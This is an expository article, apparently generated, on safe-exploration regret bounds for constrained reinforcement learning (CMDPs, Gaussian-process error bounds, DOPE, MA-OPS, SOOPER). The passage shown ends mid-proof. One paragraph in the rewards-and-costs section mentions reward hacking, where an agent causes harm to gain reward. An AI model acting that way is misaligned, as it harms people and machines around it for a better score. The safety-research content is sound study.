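# Regret guarantees for safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning

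## Learning a task without exceeding a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to control a system by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of the system, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and it learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward. The agent has to try unfamiliar actions to improve, but a bad trial on a robot or a vehicle, unlike one in a game or a simulator, can break the machine or injure someone. Safe exploration is the study of agents that continue experimenting while keeping the harm they cause under a fixed limit, both during and after learning.

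Model-based methods fit a model of how the system responds to actions and use it to plan. Some add a bonus to the reward wherever the model's error may still be large, which draws the agent towards informative places. For a few of these methods, there are proofs both that the safety limit holds in every round of learning and that the regret (the reward lost while learning) grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The fullest recent example is SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), which Wendl, As and colleagues present in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026). Their tests included one on a remote-controlled race car that takes 60 control steps a second and has to reach a marked spot behind three tyres without hitting them.

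### Rewards, costs and the budget

Write the car's position, heading and speed at step t as the state s_t, and the steering and throttle commands as the action a_t. The car then moves according to

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + ω_t

where f, the dynamics, is a fixed function that the agent does not know, and ω_t is random noise such as a slipping wheel or a bump in the floor. Each step yields a reward r(s_t, a_t), say for closeness to the goal, and a cost c(s_t, a_t). For robot navigation As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, suggest a cost of 1 for every collision.

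States, actions, dynamics, reward, cost, a distribution of starting positions and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 together make up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The task is to find the policy π that maximises the discounted reward value

J_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

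while the discounted cost value stays within the safety budget d:

J_c(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d.

E is the average over starting positions, noise and any randomness in the policy. The factor γ^t gives less weight to later steps, for both costs and rewards. With γ = 0.99, a collision at the first step uses 1 unit of budget, a collision at step 100 uses 0.37, and one at step 300, five seconds into the drive, uses 0.05. A value of d is therefore hard to interpret without knowing γ.

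Wendl and colleagues point out that a separate constraint stops the agent from causing harm to improve its performance, a form of what the AI safety literature calls reward hacking. It would be simpler to subtract the cost from the reward and maximise the difference, but a fast enough route could then outweigh a collision, and the designer would have to guess how heavily to weight the cost to rule this out.

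The constraint limits only the expected cost, so a single run can exceed the limit. Suppose d = 0.1, and a policy hits a tyre at the first step in one run out of ten and never otherwise. Its expected cost is 0.1, so it satisfies the constraint, although the run with the collision costs 1, ten times the limit. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a stricter definition of safety, under which the system must never leave a region from which the current policy can bring it back to a target state. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints that hold with high probability in particular states to future work.

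### Episodes and regret

Learning proceeds in episodes. The car starts near its mark, drives for a limited number of steps under a policy π_n, and then someone puts it back. The agent adds the recorded transitions to its data, refits its model and computes π_{n+1}. Call the best policy that respects the budget π*. The cumulative regret after N episodes is

R(N) = Σ_{n=1..N} [ J_r(π*) − J_r(π_n) ], with J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every n.

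The problem is difficult mostly because the constraint must hold for every n. If the budget had to hold only on average over training, the agent could crash throughout the first fifty episodes and compensate by being cautious later. The constraint also keeps the regret sum meaningful, because without it an unsafe agent could have negative regret by driving straight through the tyres and collecting more reward than π*.

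A bound on R(N) is useful when it is sublinear, because the average loss per episode, R(N)/N, then tends to zero. For example, if R(N) = 10√N, the total loss is 100 after 100 episodes and 200 after 400, so the average falls from 1 to 0.5. Each further fourfold increase in episodes doubles the total and halves the average. If the agent instead kept losing 1 per episode without improving, R(N) would equal N and the average would stay at 1. Regret is used to analyse the agent's performance, but the agent cannot compute it because it does not know the value of π*.

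Many proofs in the field instead bound the simple regret J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂), where π̂ is the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. This measure leaves out the reward lost during learning. For example, an agent might spend 300 episodes circling on open floor to measure how the tyres grip, earning 5 units less reward in each than the best policy would, and then return a policy only 0.1 short of the best. Its simple regret is 0.1, but its cumulative regret is at least 1,500. That lost reward doesn't matter in a simulator, but it does on a machine that is supposed to do its job while it learns.

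If the cumulative regret is small, at least one of the policies the agent used must be good, because the best of them loses no more than the average. However, finding a good policy does not guarantee that the cumulative regret is small. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, make the first point for a simpler problem, and add that methods designed for pure exploration, which have sharp guarantees on the final answer, give no bound on the cumulative loss.

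### A learned model with error bounds

After n episodes the agent has a mean prediction μ_n(s, a) of where the car goes next and an epistemic uncertainty σ_n(s, a), the part of the possible error that more data would remove. The noise ω_t, which comes from effects such as bumps in the floor, remains however much the car drives. Its standard deviation is σ, without a subscript.

The proofs usually obtain μ_n and σ_n from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its main ingredient is the kernel k(x, x'), which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together. Here an input x is a pair of state and action, and each coordinate of the next state gets its own Gaussian process. Cornering left at 2.0 metres per second and at 2.1 should have a kernel value near 1, while cornering and reversing should have one near 0. Given measurements y at n inputs, the prediction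 and its variance have closed formulas:

μ_n(x) = k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_n²(x) = k(x, x) − k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ k_n(x)

Here K_n contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, k_n(x) contains those between x and the measured inputs, and λ reflects the measurement noise. With one measurement, k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.1, the uncertainty σ_n falls from 1 to 0.30 at the measured input, to 0.51 at an input with kernel value 0.9, and only to 0.995 at one with kernel value 0.1. The agent therefore learns a lot about similar turns from one left turn, but almost nothing about reversing. The uncertainty depends on where the car has been, and the second formula does not include the measured values y, so the agent can calculate before a drive how much a given path would reduce the uncertainty.

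These formulas are reliable only to the extent that the kernel suits the car's dynamics. The proofs assume that the true dynamics f are a fixed function, not a random draw from the Gaussian process, and that the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is at most a known number B. The RKHS is the set of functions that can be built from the kernel, and the norm measures how rough a function is relative to that kernel. This interpretation follows from an inequality in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017): a function's values at two inputs differ by at most its norm times a distance defined by the kernel. If k(x, x) = 1 everywhere and two inputs have kernel value 0.98, that distance is 0.2. A function with norm 1 can then change by at most 0.2 between them, and a function with norm 5 by at most 1. A small B rules out sudden jumps, so the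 agent can use what it has learned to make predictions where it has no data.

From B one gets error bounds. A model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a) − μ_n(s, a)| ≤ β_n σ_n(s, a)

holds, coordinate by coordinate, for all states and actions and in all episodes at once. The demand is much stronger than the usual one, that 95 per cent of error bars should cover the truth. A planner searches through thousands of imagined drives for one with a high reward and a low cost. If the bounds fail anywhere, the search is likely to end up precisely there. The probability δ also covers the whole of learning: with δ = 0.05 there is a 5 per cent chance that the bounds fail at some time, not a fresh 5 per cent in each episode.

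For a single unknown function Chowdhury and Gopalan give the width as

β_n = B + σ √( 2(Γ_{n−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

Γ is the maximum information gain, which the next paragraph discusses. With B = 1, σ = 0.1, Γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 1.53. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent increases β only to 1.60, because δ appears in a logarithm under a square root. An error in B is more serious, because B enters the width directly and the agent cannot determine B from its data.

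Information gain measures how much noisy measurements reduce the uncertainty about the whole function. For a Gaussian process it equals ½ log det(I + σ⁻²K), where K is the kernel matrix of the measured inputs and σ² is the noise variance. With k(x, x) = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the first measurement gives a gain of 1.20. A second measurement at an unrelated input adds another 1.20, but repeating the first adds only 0.32. Γ_n is the largest total gain possible from n measurements, so it measures how hard the function is to learn. If a few measurements remove nearly all the uncertainty, Γ_n soon almost stops growing. For very smooth kernels, it grows like a power of log n.

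### Optimism for rewards, pessimism for costs

A simplified driving task with only one choice shows how these quantities produce a regret bound. Before each episode the agent sets the cruising speed x, and afterwards it observes a noisy reward whose mean is an unknown function g(x). There is no safety limit yet. The GP-UCB algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues picks the x with the largest upper bound, μ(x) + βσ(x). This combines two simpler rules that they reject. An agent that always chooses the speed with the largest σ_n learns about g everywhere, including at useless speeds, while one that always chooses the speed with the best predicted reward tends to get stuck at the first decent value. GP-UCB is called optimistic because it judges each speed by the best reward that the data still allow.

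The proof takes three steps. Let x* be the best speed and x_n the chosen one. The upper bound at x_n is at least as high as the upper bound at x*, which in turn is at least g(x*). The true value g(x_n) cannot lie more than 2βσ(x_n) below its own upper bound. The loss in episode n is therefore at most 2βσ(x_n), so the agent only loses much when it picks a speed about which it had much to learn. Secondly, such occasions run out. Every visit to an uncertain input yields information, and the squares of the uncertainties at the visited inputs add up to no more than a constant C times Γ_N. Lastly, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the bound on the squares into a bound on the sum:

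R(N) ≤ 2β_N √(C N Γ_N).

This bound is the √N from the earlier example multiplied by factors that depend on how hard g is to learn. Since β_N contains the square root of Γ_N, the bound is sublinear only if Γ_N grows more slowly than √N. Srinivas and colleagues proved the first bounds of this kind for Gaussian processes, and Chowdhury and Gopalan later tightened them by using a smaller β.

Driving a car takes hundreds of linked choices, and small errors in the predicted position feed into the next prediction. Optimism in its pure form would now require a search over all policies and, for each policy, over all dynamics within the error bounds. The intrinsic reward, or exploration bonus, avoids the second search. The agent simulates drives with the mean model μ_n alone and maximises

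E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + λ‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖ ) ].

This works because a policy's value under any plausible dynamics differs from its value under the mean model by at most a constant times the uncertainty the policy accumulates along its path. If λ is at least that constant, the value under the mean model plus λ times the accumulated uncertainty is an upper bound on the true value. The agent is therefore optimistic without searching for the most favourable dynamics.

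The agent has to be pessimistic about costs and judge a policy by the highest cost the data still allow. Wendl and colleagues use the same device: they add a multiple of ‖σ_n‖ to the cost at every step, which gives an upper bound on the true expected cost whenever the model is calibrated. If this bound is at most d, the policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Uncertainty therefore makes an unfamiliar route more attractive but also harder to approve as safe.

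### Why the agent must also expand what it can certify

Without constraints, optimism is enough for exploration, because the agent can try whatever looks promising and learn from its mistakes. A safety limit that holds from the first episode removes this freedom. The agent may use only policies it can certify as having a pessimistic cost within the budget, and at the start there are few of these, possibly none. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that safe learning is impossible without further assumptions, and give the example of a self-driving car, which random exploratory actions would almost certainly crash. They assume an initial policy that is safe in some small region. Wendl and colleagues assume a cautious prior policy from a simulator or old data, and As and colleagues assume a non-empty set of safe policies.

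The certified set may exclude π* even though π* is safe. Suppose the car has three ways to drive and a budget of d = 0.5. Let the pessimistic cost be the expected cost plus 0.1 times the accumulated uncertainty.

| Drive | Expected reward | Expected cost | Accumulated uncertainty | Pessimistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide loop around the tyres to the goal | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Tight weaving on open floor | 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |
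| Straight through the gap between the tyres | 9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.60 |

The gap is the best route and well within the budget, but the agent has too little data on how the car behaves in tight turns to certify it. Of the two remaining drives, an optimistic agent with a bonus weight of λ = 0.5 scores the loop at 5.1 and the weaving at 4, so it takes the loop in this episode and every later one. The loop yields no data on tight turns, so the pessimistic cost of the gap stays at 0.60. The agent therefore keeps losing 4 units per episode, and its regret grows linearly despite its optimism.

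Weaving would help because it is safe and involves the same kind of turn as the gap, although its reward is too low to justify choosing it even on the most favourable assumptions. Suppose ten episodes of weaving reduce the uncertainty along the gap route from 3 to 1. The pessimistic cost there drops to 0.40, and the agent may use the route. The ten episodes add 60 units of regret, while staying with the loop adds 4 per episode, so weaving first results in less total regret if learning lasts longer than fifteen episodes. Gathering data to certify more policies is called expansion, and it is a third need beside exploration (finding out which options are good) and exploitation (using the best known option). According to As and colleagues, optimism and Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn plausible function, do not meet this need because both explore only where the reward might be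 high.

Their own algorithm, ActSafe, treats expansion as a separate stage. For a fixed number of episodes, it chooses the certified policy with the largest accumulated uncertainty, without using the task reward. Then it switches to the task reward. In the example, it would correctly begin with the weaving. Wendl and colleagues object to such two-stage methods because the agent uses computation and driving time on a policy unrelated to its task, and because the theory can bound only the simple regret.

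The alternative is to keep the task reward throughout and make the bonus large enough to drive expansion as well. With λ = 2 instead of 0.5, the weaving scores 7 and the loop 5.4, so the agent weaves. Once the gap is certified, it scores 9 + 2 × 1 = 11, and the agent goes through it without being told to change stages. SOOPER's objective has this form, with a bonus weight that is the sum of one term for exploration and one for expansion. SOOPER hands control to the prior policy when the budget is at risk, rather than keeping an explicit list of certified policies.

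## Proofs for environments with finitely many states

Researchers first combined √K regret with safety in every episode for problems whose states all fit in a table. K is the number of learning episodes, written N in the formulas above, and counts of past visits replace the Gaussian process. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) tests its algorithm on a problem of this kind, in which a wireless base station streams video to a device. At each of ten steps, the station chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers it with probability 0.1. The state is the number of packets in the device's buffer, from 0 to 20. An empty buffer stalls the video, but the station may use the fast service only five times per episode on average.

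This gives S = 21 states, A = 2 actions, H = 10 steps and a safety budget of d = 5. There is no discounting. The cost of each step is between 0 and 1, so the total cost of an episode is at most H.

OptCMDP, an algorithm from 2020, has √K regret on such problems, but its total constraint violation also grows like √K. AlwaysSafe (2021) avoids violations but has no regret bound. According to *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the first algorithm with both a regret bound and a guarantee of no violations was OptPess-LP, also from 2021. It adds a bonus to the reward and a penalty to the cost. DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration) does the same and is also optimistic about the transition probabilities, which lowers the regret bound by a factor of √S.

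### How DOPE chooses a policy

The agent keeps a separate count n for each combination of step, state and action, 420 in the streaming problem. If a fraction p̂ of the n tries led to a particular next state, the true probability should lie within

β = √( 4 p̂(1 − p̂) L / n ) + 14L / (3n), with L = ln(2SAHK/δ),

of p̂. For K = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, L is about 21. At p̂ = 0.5 the width β is 1.45 after 100 tries, 0.24 after 1,000 and 0.056 after 10,000. The interval after 100 tries is useless, because every probability lies between 0 and 1. In return, all the intervals hold at once, in all episodes, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This is the tabular form of a calibrated model.

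Let B(s, a) be the sum of the widths β over all possible next states, and let w(s, a) be the width of a similar interval for the estimated reward ȓ and cost ĉ, which shrinks like 1/√n. DOPE plans with a pessimistic cost and an optimistic reward:

c̄ = ĉ + w + H·B

r̄ = ȓ + (3H/(d − d_b))·w + (H²/(d − d_b))·B

Here d_b is the expected cost of a safe baseline policy π_b. The agent must know both π_b and d_b in advance, and d_b must be below d. The penalty multiplies B by H because a wrong prediction of the next state can change the cost of the remaining steps by at most H. (Bura and colleagues minimise an objective cost and therefore subtract the bonus. The signs here are for a reward.)

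In each episode DOPE searches over all policies and all transition models within the intervals, and picks the pair with the highest optimistic reward whose pessimistic cost is at most d. The favourable model is also used to calculate the cost. This is safe because a policy's true cost exceeds its cost under any model in the set by at most the accumulated model error, which the penalty covers. Strictly, two models in the set can lie on opposite sides of p̂ and differ by 2β, so the penalty should be 2H·B, as Yu and colleagues state it. The correction changes the constant but not the growth rate.

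The usual method of planning backwards from the last step fails under a budget, and the best policy may have to choose actions at random. DOPE therefore optimises over the probabilities z_h(s, a, s') that at step h the system is in s, the agent takes a and the system moves to s'. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in z, as are the constraints that the probability flowing into a state equals the probability flowing out and that the implied transition probabilities stay within β of p̂. The search is therefore a linear program, with HS²A = 8,820 variables in the streaming example. Dividing the probability of each state–action pair by the probability of the state gives the policy.

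Early on, the penalties are so large that no policy passes the test, so DOPE runs the baseline for the first K₀ episodes. To see how long this takes, note that the baseline itself passes once the uncertainty along its path falls to d − d_b. If it still failed after K′ episodes, the uncertainties would add up to more than K′(d − d_b). But every visit narrows the intervals, and the sum over K′ episodes is at most about S√(AH⁴K′). Both statements can hold only while K′ is below

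K₀ = Õ( S²AH⁴ / (d − d_b)² ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. Yu and colleagues found a flaw in this step. The argument needs widths that never increase, whereas β contains p̂(1 − p̂), which can rise as data arrive. They repair it with a slightly larger width that can only shrink.

### Why the baseline's safety gap divides the bound

With probability at least 1 − 5δ DOPE respects the budget in every episode, and with the same probability its regret satisfies

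R(K) ≤ Õ( S H³ √(AK) / (d − d_b) ).

The safety gap d − d_b matters because the penalty may exclude the best safe policy π*. Suppose π* costs exactly the budget of 5, and the agent's uncertainty adds a penalty of 1. The pessimistic cost of π* is then 6, which exceeds the budget. The agent could still choose at random before each episode, running the baseline with probability x and π* otherwise. If the baseline costs 1 and its own penalty is negligible, the mixture just meets the budget when 6(1 − x) + x = 5, so x = 0.2. If the baseline costs 3, x has to be 1/3. A baseline whose cost is close to the budget frees little of it in each episode, so the agent must run the baseline more often.

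The mixture gives up at most xH of reward, which the bonus must offset. In the first case the mixture's expected penalty is 0.8, which equals x(d − d_b) = 0.2 × 4, and this equality holds in general. A bonus of H/(d − d_b) times the penalty therefore adds xH, the most the mixture can lose. The policy that DOPE selects then looks at least as good as π*, so its true loss is at most the sum of its bonuses and model errors. The penalties add up to about SH²√(AK) over K episodes, and multiplying by H/(d − d_b) gives the bound.

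Halving the gap doubles this bound. In the streaming problem with d_b = 1, and with all hidden constants and logarithms set to 1, the bound is about 7,400√K, which averages 3.7 per episode after 4 million episodes. With d_b = 3, the average after 4 million episodes is 7.4, and it falls to 3.7 only after 16 million. The baseline phase grows fourfold, from about 550,000 episodes to 2.2 million.

These figures show how the bound scales, but they don't predict regret. Õ also hides terms from the proof that do not grow with K. One of them, S⁴H⁹A/(d − d_b)², is 2.4 × 10¹³ for d_b = 1. Since an episode can lose at most 10, the full bound is worse than the trivial one for the first 2.4 trillion episodes.

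### What DOPE did in simulation

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptCMDP and OptPess-LP on three small problems, averaging over 20 random seeds. Two of the problems were video streaming and a shop that orders stock for a seven-day week and stores at most six items. In the third, an agent on a circle of three states either moves on at no cost or stays put at a cost of 1. They ran the two variants of AlwaysSafe only on the circle, because AlwaysSafe needs a problem whose safety-relevant part can be modeled separately.

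DOPE, OptPess-LP and AlwaysSafe never exceeded the budget, but OptCMDP exceeded it on all three problems. The regret results appear only as curves. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the baseline, then roughly as √K. In the stock problem, the change came at K₀, as the theory predicts. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly at the end of the streaming and stock runs, because its heavy penalties kept it on the baseline. Both variants of AlwaysSafe also failed to reach √K growth on the circle. OptCMDP had lower regret than DOPE on the streaming and stock problems, so the safety guarantee did reduce reward.

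Bura and colleagues computed a baseline by solving each problem with its true transition probabilities and a much tighter budget, between 10 and 20 per cent of the real one (the main text and the appendix disagree on the exact share). The baseline was therefore the best policy for that budget and its cost was known exactly, but someone with a real machine would have neither advantage.

They also tested different baselines, and those closer to the budget gave somewhat lower regret, even though their smaller gap makes the bound larger. This is probably because a baseline that uses more of the budget also earns more reward, while the proof uses the maximum loss H for every baseline episode. The 1/(d − d_b) factor describes the worst case, and in these tests the baseline's reward seems to have mattered more than the gap.

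### Violations that cancel

Many algorithms with √K guarantees for constrained problems bound only the sum of J_c(π_k) − d over all episodes, so they keep to the limit only on average over training. With a limit of five, a station that alternates between seven and three uses of the fast service has a total violation of zero after 1,000 episodes, even though it broke the limit in 500 of them. Summing only the positive parts gives a total of 1,000.

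Lagrangian methods do alternate in this way. They subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. They raise the penalty after the policy exceeds the cost limit and lower it after the policy stays below, so the policy tends to swing from one side of the limit to the other. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives this oscillation as the reason earlier Lagrangian methods had sublinear bounds only with cancelling, while OptCMDP had them without. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) reports simulations on random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflict. Standard Lagrangian methods could have linear regret when good and bad episodes were not allowed to offset each other, while versions with an added regularising term did not.

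The proven rate for the regularised method was K^0.93, at which halving the average loss takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improves this to √K for both regret and violation without cancelling, so halving the average takes four times as many episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) plans with a safety margin that shrinks over time. This keeps the total violation nearly constant, but regret grows like K^(5/6), so halving the average regret takes 64 times as many episodes.

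All of these results still allow some unsafe episodes. So does *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), which tightens the limit during planning so that the resulting policy strictly respects the original limit. Zuo and Stradi (2026) point out in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that bounds of this type concern the policy returned at the end and do not require safety while the agent collects data.

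### Faster rates and lower bounds

DOPE+, the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, lowers the regret bound by a factor of √H. DOPE sets its penalty as if a wrong prediction at any step could change the remaining cost by the full H. Yu and colleagues instead track the variance of the remaining cost. Summed over an episode, this variance is at most about H², because the total cost never exceeds H, whereas the step-by-step worst case gives H³. The main coefficient of the penalty changes from 2H to 8√H, which is smaller only when H is above 16, and the new penalty also has extra terms. DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE in a test on a three-state problem with H = 30, with five runs of 200,000 episodes, and neither algorithm broke the limit.

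Even without a safety constraint, no algorithm can guarantee regret below H^1.5 √(SAK). The DOPE+ bound is larger by a factor of √S · H/(d − d_b), which is about 11 in the streaming example. Part of this gap is due to the safety constraint. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves that, for violations to grow more slowly than √K, regret must depend on how much slack a strictly safe policy has.

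In the long run, however, the slack that matters is ρ, the largest gap to the budget that any policy achieves, rather than the baseline's gap. In the streaming problem ρ = 5, because a station that always uses the slow service spends nothing. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm MA-OPS first searches for a policy whose gap is at least ρ/2, then uses it as the new baseline. During the search it mixes each candidate with the old baseline. If a candidate might cost up to 9 and the baseline costs 3, it runs the candidate with probability 1/3, for an expected cost of at most 5. The guarantee covers the cost averaged over this random choice, so the expected cost may be 9 in an episode where the candidate runs.

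MA-OPS has regret of order √K/ρ + 1/((d − d_b)ρ), ignoring other factors. The baseline's gap, d − d_b, now affects only the second term, which does not grow with K. MA-OPS also allows rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes. It requires only an upper bound on the baseline's cost, although a loose bound makes the known gap smaller.

Zuo and Stradi prove that both terms are unavoidable for an algorithm that is safe in every episode. For the √K/ρ term, they compare two problems. The most rewarding action has a cost equal to the limit in one problem and about 1/√K above it in the other. K episodes are too few to tell the problems apart reliably, so a safe agent must allow for the excess in both. It can offset the excess by using a policy with slack ρ with probability 1/(ρ√K). Over K episodes, the lost reward adds up to √K/ρ, which is about 1,000 when K = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1.

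The one-off term comes from two problems with different safe actions. Until the agent knows which problem it faces, it can give these actions a total probability of only about (d − d_b)/ρ, where d − d_b is the baseline's gap. Each try yields information of order ρ², so an episode yields about (d − d_b)ρ on average, and the agent needs about 1/((d − d_b)ρ) episodes to tell the problems apart.

| Algorithm | Regret (leading term) | Total violation without cancelling |
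|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H²S√(AK) | H²S√(AK) |
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/(d − d_b) | 0 |
| DOPE | H³S√(AK)/(d − d_b) | 0 |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 S√(AK)/(d − d_b) | 0 |
| MA-OPS | H³S√(AK)/ρ | 0 |

MA-OPS has a smaller leading term than DOPE+ when d − d_b is below ρ/√H, which is 1.6 in the streaming problem. There, DOPE+ has the better rate if the baseline uses the fast service once per episode, and MA-OPS does if the baseline uses it four times.

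### Why counting fails for continuous control

A car's position and speed never repeat exactly, so nearly every count would stay at zero or one and the intervals would never shrink. Dividing states and actions into a grid would make them repeat. Using 20 cells each for the two position coordinates, heading and speed gives 160,000 states, and using 20 each for steering and throttle gives 400 actions. But for a 300-step drive, the linear program would then have about 3 × 10¹⁵ variables, and the agent would have to solve it again before every drive.

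A finer grid also slows learning. Halving the cell width multiplies S by 16 and A by 4, and DOPE then needs 1,024 times as many episodes for the same bound on the average loss. With a coarse grid, the transition probabilities differ within a cell, so the intervals may no longer contain the true values. The underlying problem is that DOPE learns each cell separately, so it learns nothing about a left turn at 2.1 metres per second from a thousand left turns at 2.0 if the two speeds fall in different cells. Bura and colleagues restrict their claims to finite problems and leave methods that generalise between states to future work.

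Some later proofs give bounds that don't depend on the number of states. Zuo and Stradi mention a 2025 result by Kitamura and others that keeps every episode safe under linear function approximation, where the dynamics are linear in features that the designer supplies. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) lets the agent learn the features itself, and its bound holds for continuous states. But regret and violation both grow like K^(3/4), and the bound leaves out the rewards and violations of the auxiliary trajectories in each round. The bound also grows with the number of actions to the power 1.5, so continuous controls such as steering and throttle would still have to be discretized.

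## Uncertainty bonuses in continuous environments

DOPE can search over policies and transition models together because, with finitely many states, both fit into one linear program. For a car, exact optimistic planning would have to solve

max_π max_{f ∈ M_n} J_r(π, f)

where M_n is the set of all dynamics functions within the error bounds and J_r(π, f) is the reward value that π would have if the dynamics were f. The inner search is over whole functions, with a constraint at each of infinitely many inputs. The problem is also not convex, because changing f at one position alters every later position on the drive, so a planner can get stuck on a model that is only locally the most favourable.

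In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) describe the most efficient solver they know of, a 2020 method that gives the planner extra controls. For a car, the planner chooses the steering and throttle at every step, and also which state within the error bounds the car will reach next. A car with six state coordinates therefore has eight controls instead of two, and a 300-step plan contains 2,400 numbers instead of 600. Sukhija and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for high-dimensional systems.

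Some rules need less computation but have other problems. Planning with μ_n alone can fail on tasks that are hard to explore, for example when large actions carry a penalty. Thompson sampling requires drawing a complete function from the posterior distribution, which is often intractable. SOMBRL (Scalable and Optimistic Model-Based RL) also plans with μ_n alone but adds the exploration bonus λ_n‖σ_n‖ to the reward at every step. J_n(π) denotes the resulting score of a policy π. Only the reward changes, so any existing planner or learning algorithm can maximise J_n. The agent is greedy when λ_n = 0 and explores without regard to the task as λ_n goes to infinity.

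Wendl and colleagues credit SOOPER's intrinsic reward to *Optimism via Intrinsic Rewards*, a 2025 workshop paper that has the same six authors as *SOMBRL* and appears to be an earlier version of it.

### The value-difference lemma

SOMBRL, ActSafe and SOOPER all use the inequality behind the bonus, which limits how far a policy's value under the true dynamics can differ from its value under the mean model. The first two papers mostly consider drives of exactly T steps without discounting, so J is a plain sum here. Let g be a reward or cost between 0 and G per step, and let

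U_n(π, f) = E[ Σ_t ‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖ ]

be the uncertainty that π accumulates when the car follows f. If the model is calibrated, then for every policy

|J_g(π, f) − J_g(π, μ_n)| ≤ λ_n U_n(π, μ_n), with λ_n = G T β_n / σ.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write out the proof. It starts with a series of mixed drives, all under the same policy. In mixed drive k, the car obeys μ_n for the first k steps and f from then on. Drive 0 therefore follows the true dynamics throughout, and drive T follows the mean model throughout. The difference between their values is the sum of the T differences between neighbouring drives, and neighbours differ in a single transition. Writing V_{t+1}(s) for the value of the remaining steps under f, starting from s, this gives

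J_g(π, μ_n) − J_g(π, f) = E[ Σ_t V_{t+1}(μ_n(s_t, a_t) + ω_t) − V_{t+1}(f(s_t, a_t) + ω_t) ],

where the states s_t are those of a drive under μ_n.

Each term compares the remaining value at two slightly different next states. That value could change abruptly between neighbouring positions, for instance at the edge of a tyre, but the noise ω_t smooths it out. Both next states are random, with bell curves of the same width σ around centres that lie ‖μ_n − f‖ apart. If the centres are close together relative to σ, the curves nearly coincide, and so do the average values. Since V lies between 0 and TG, a lemma from *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (Kakade and colleagues, 2020) limits the difference to

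TG · min( ‖μ_n(s_t, a_t) − f(s_t, a_t)‖ / σ, 1 ).

For example, if the prediction is 1 millimetre off and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the averages differ by at most 10 per cent of TG. The exact overlap of the two curves gives 4 per cent, so the lemma is somewhat loose. Calibration bounds the prediction error by β_n‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖, and summing over the steps gives the result.

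Swapping f and μ_n in the argument gives the same inequality with U_n(π, f) on the right. The planner needs the version with μ_n because it can simulate only the mean model. The regret proof also needs the version with f because the data come only from real drives.

The constant λ_n is very large, at 4,500 for G = 1, T = 300, β_n = 1.5 and σ = 0.1. The value lies between 0 and 300, so the inequality is informative only when the accumulated uncertainty is below 0.067, or about 0.0002 per step. The proof allows every one-step error to change the rest of the drive as much as possible, while a real controller would correct most small errors within a few steps.

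The noise is in the denominator of λ_n, so for the same β_n, a car with a tenth of the noise has a λ_n ten times as large. Vignola and colleagues note that one can drop the Gaussian assumption if rewards, costs, dynamics and policies are Lipschitz continuous, meaning their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. The number of episodes needed then grows exponentially with T. For instance, if each step can enlarge an error by 10 per cent, 100 steps can enlarge it nearly 14,000 times.

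For discounted problems, Wendl and colleagues use

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √D) β_N / σ

where D is the number of state coordinates and C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the bound on the kernel. The factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99, takes the place of T. The factor 1 + √D is about 3.4 for six coordinates and does not appear in the derivation by Vignola and colleagues.

### Regret without a safety limit

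The lemma makes J_n(π) an upper bound on the true value of every policy π. Since π_n maximises J_n, its score J_n(π_n) is at least J_n(π*), which is at least the true value of π*. The loss in episode n is therefore at most J_n(π_n) − J_r(π_n, f). This difference consists of the bonus, λ_n U_n(π_n, μ_n), and the error of the mean model, which the lemma limits to the same amount. Together they give

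J_r(π*, f) − J_r(π_n, f) ≤ 2λ_n U_n(π_n, μ_n).

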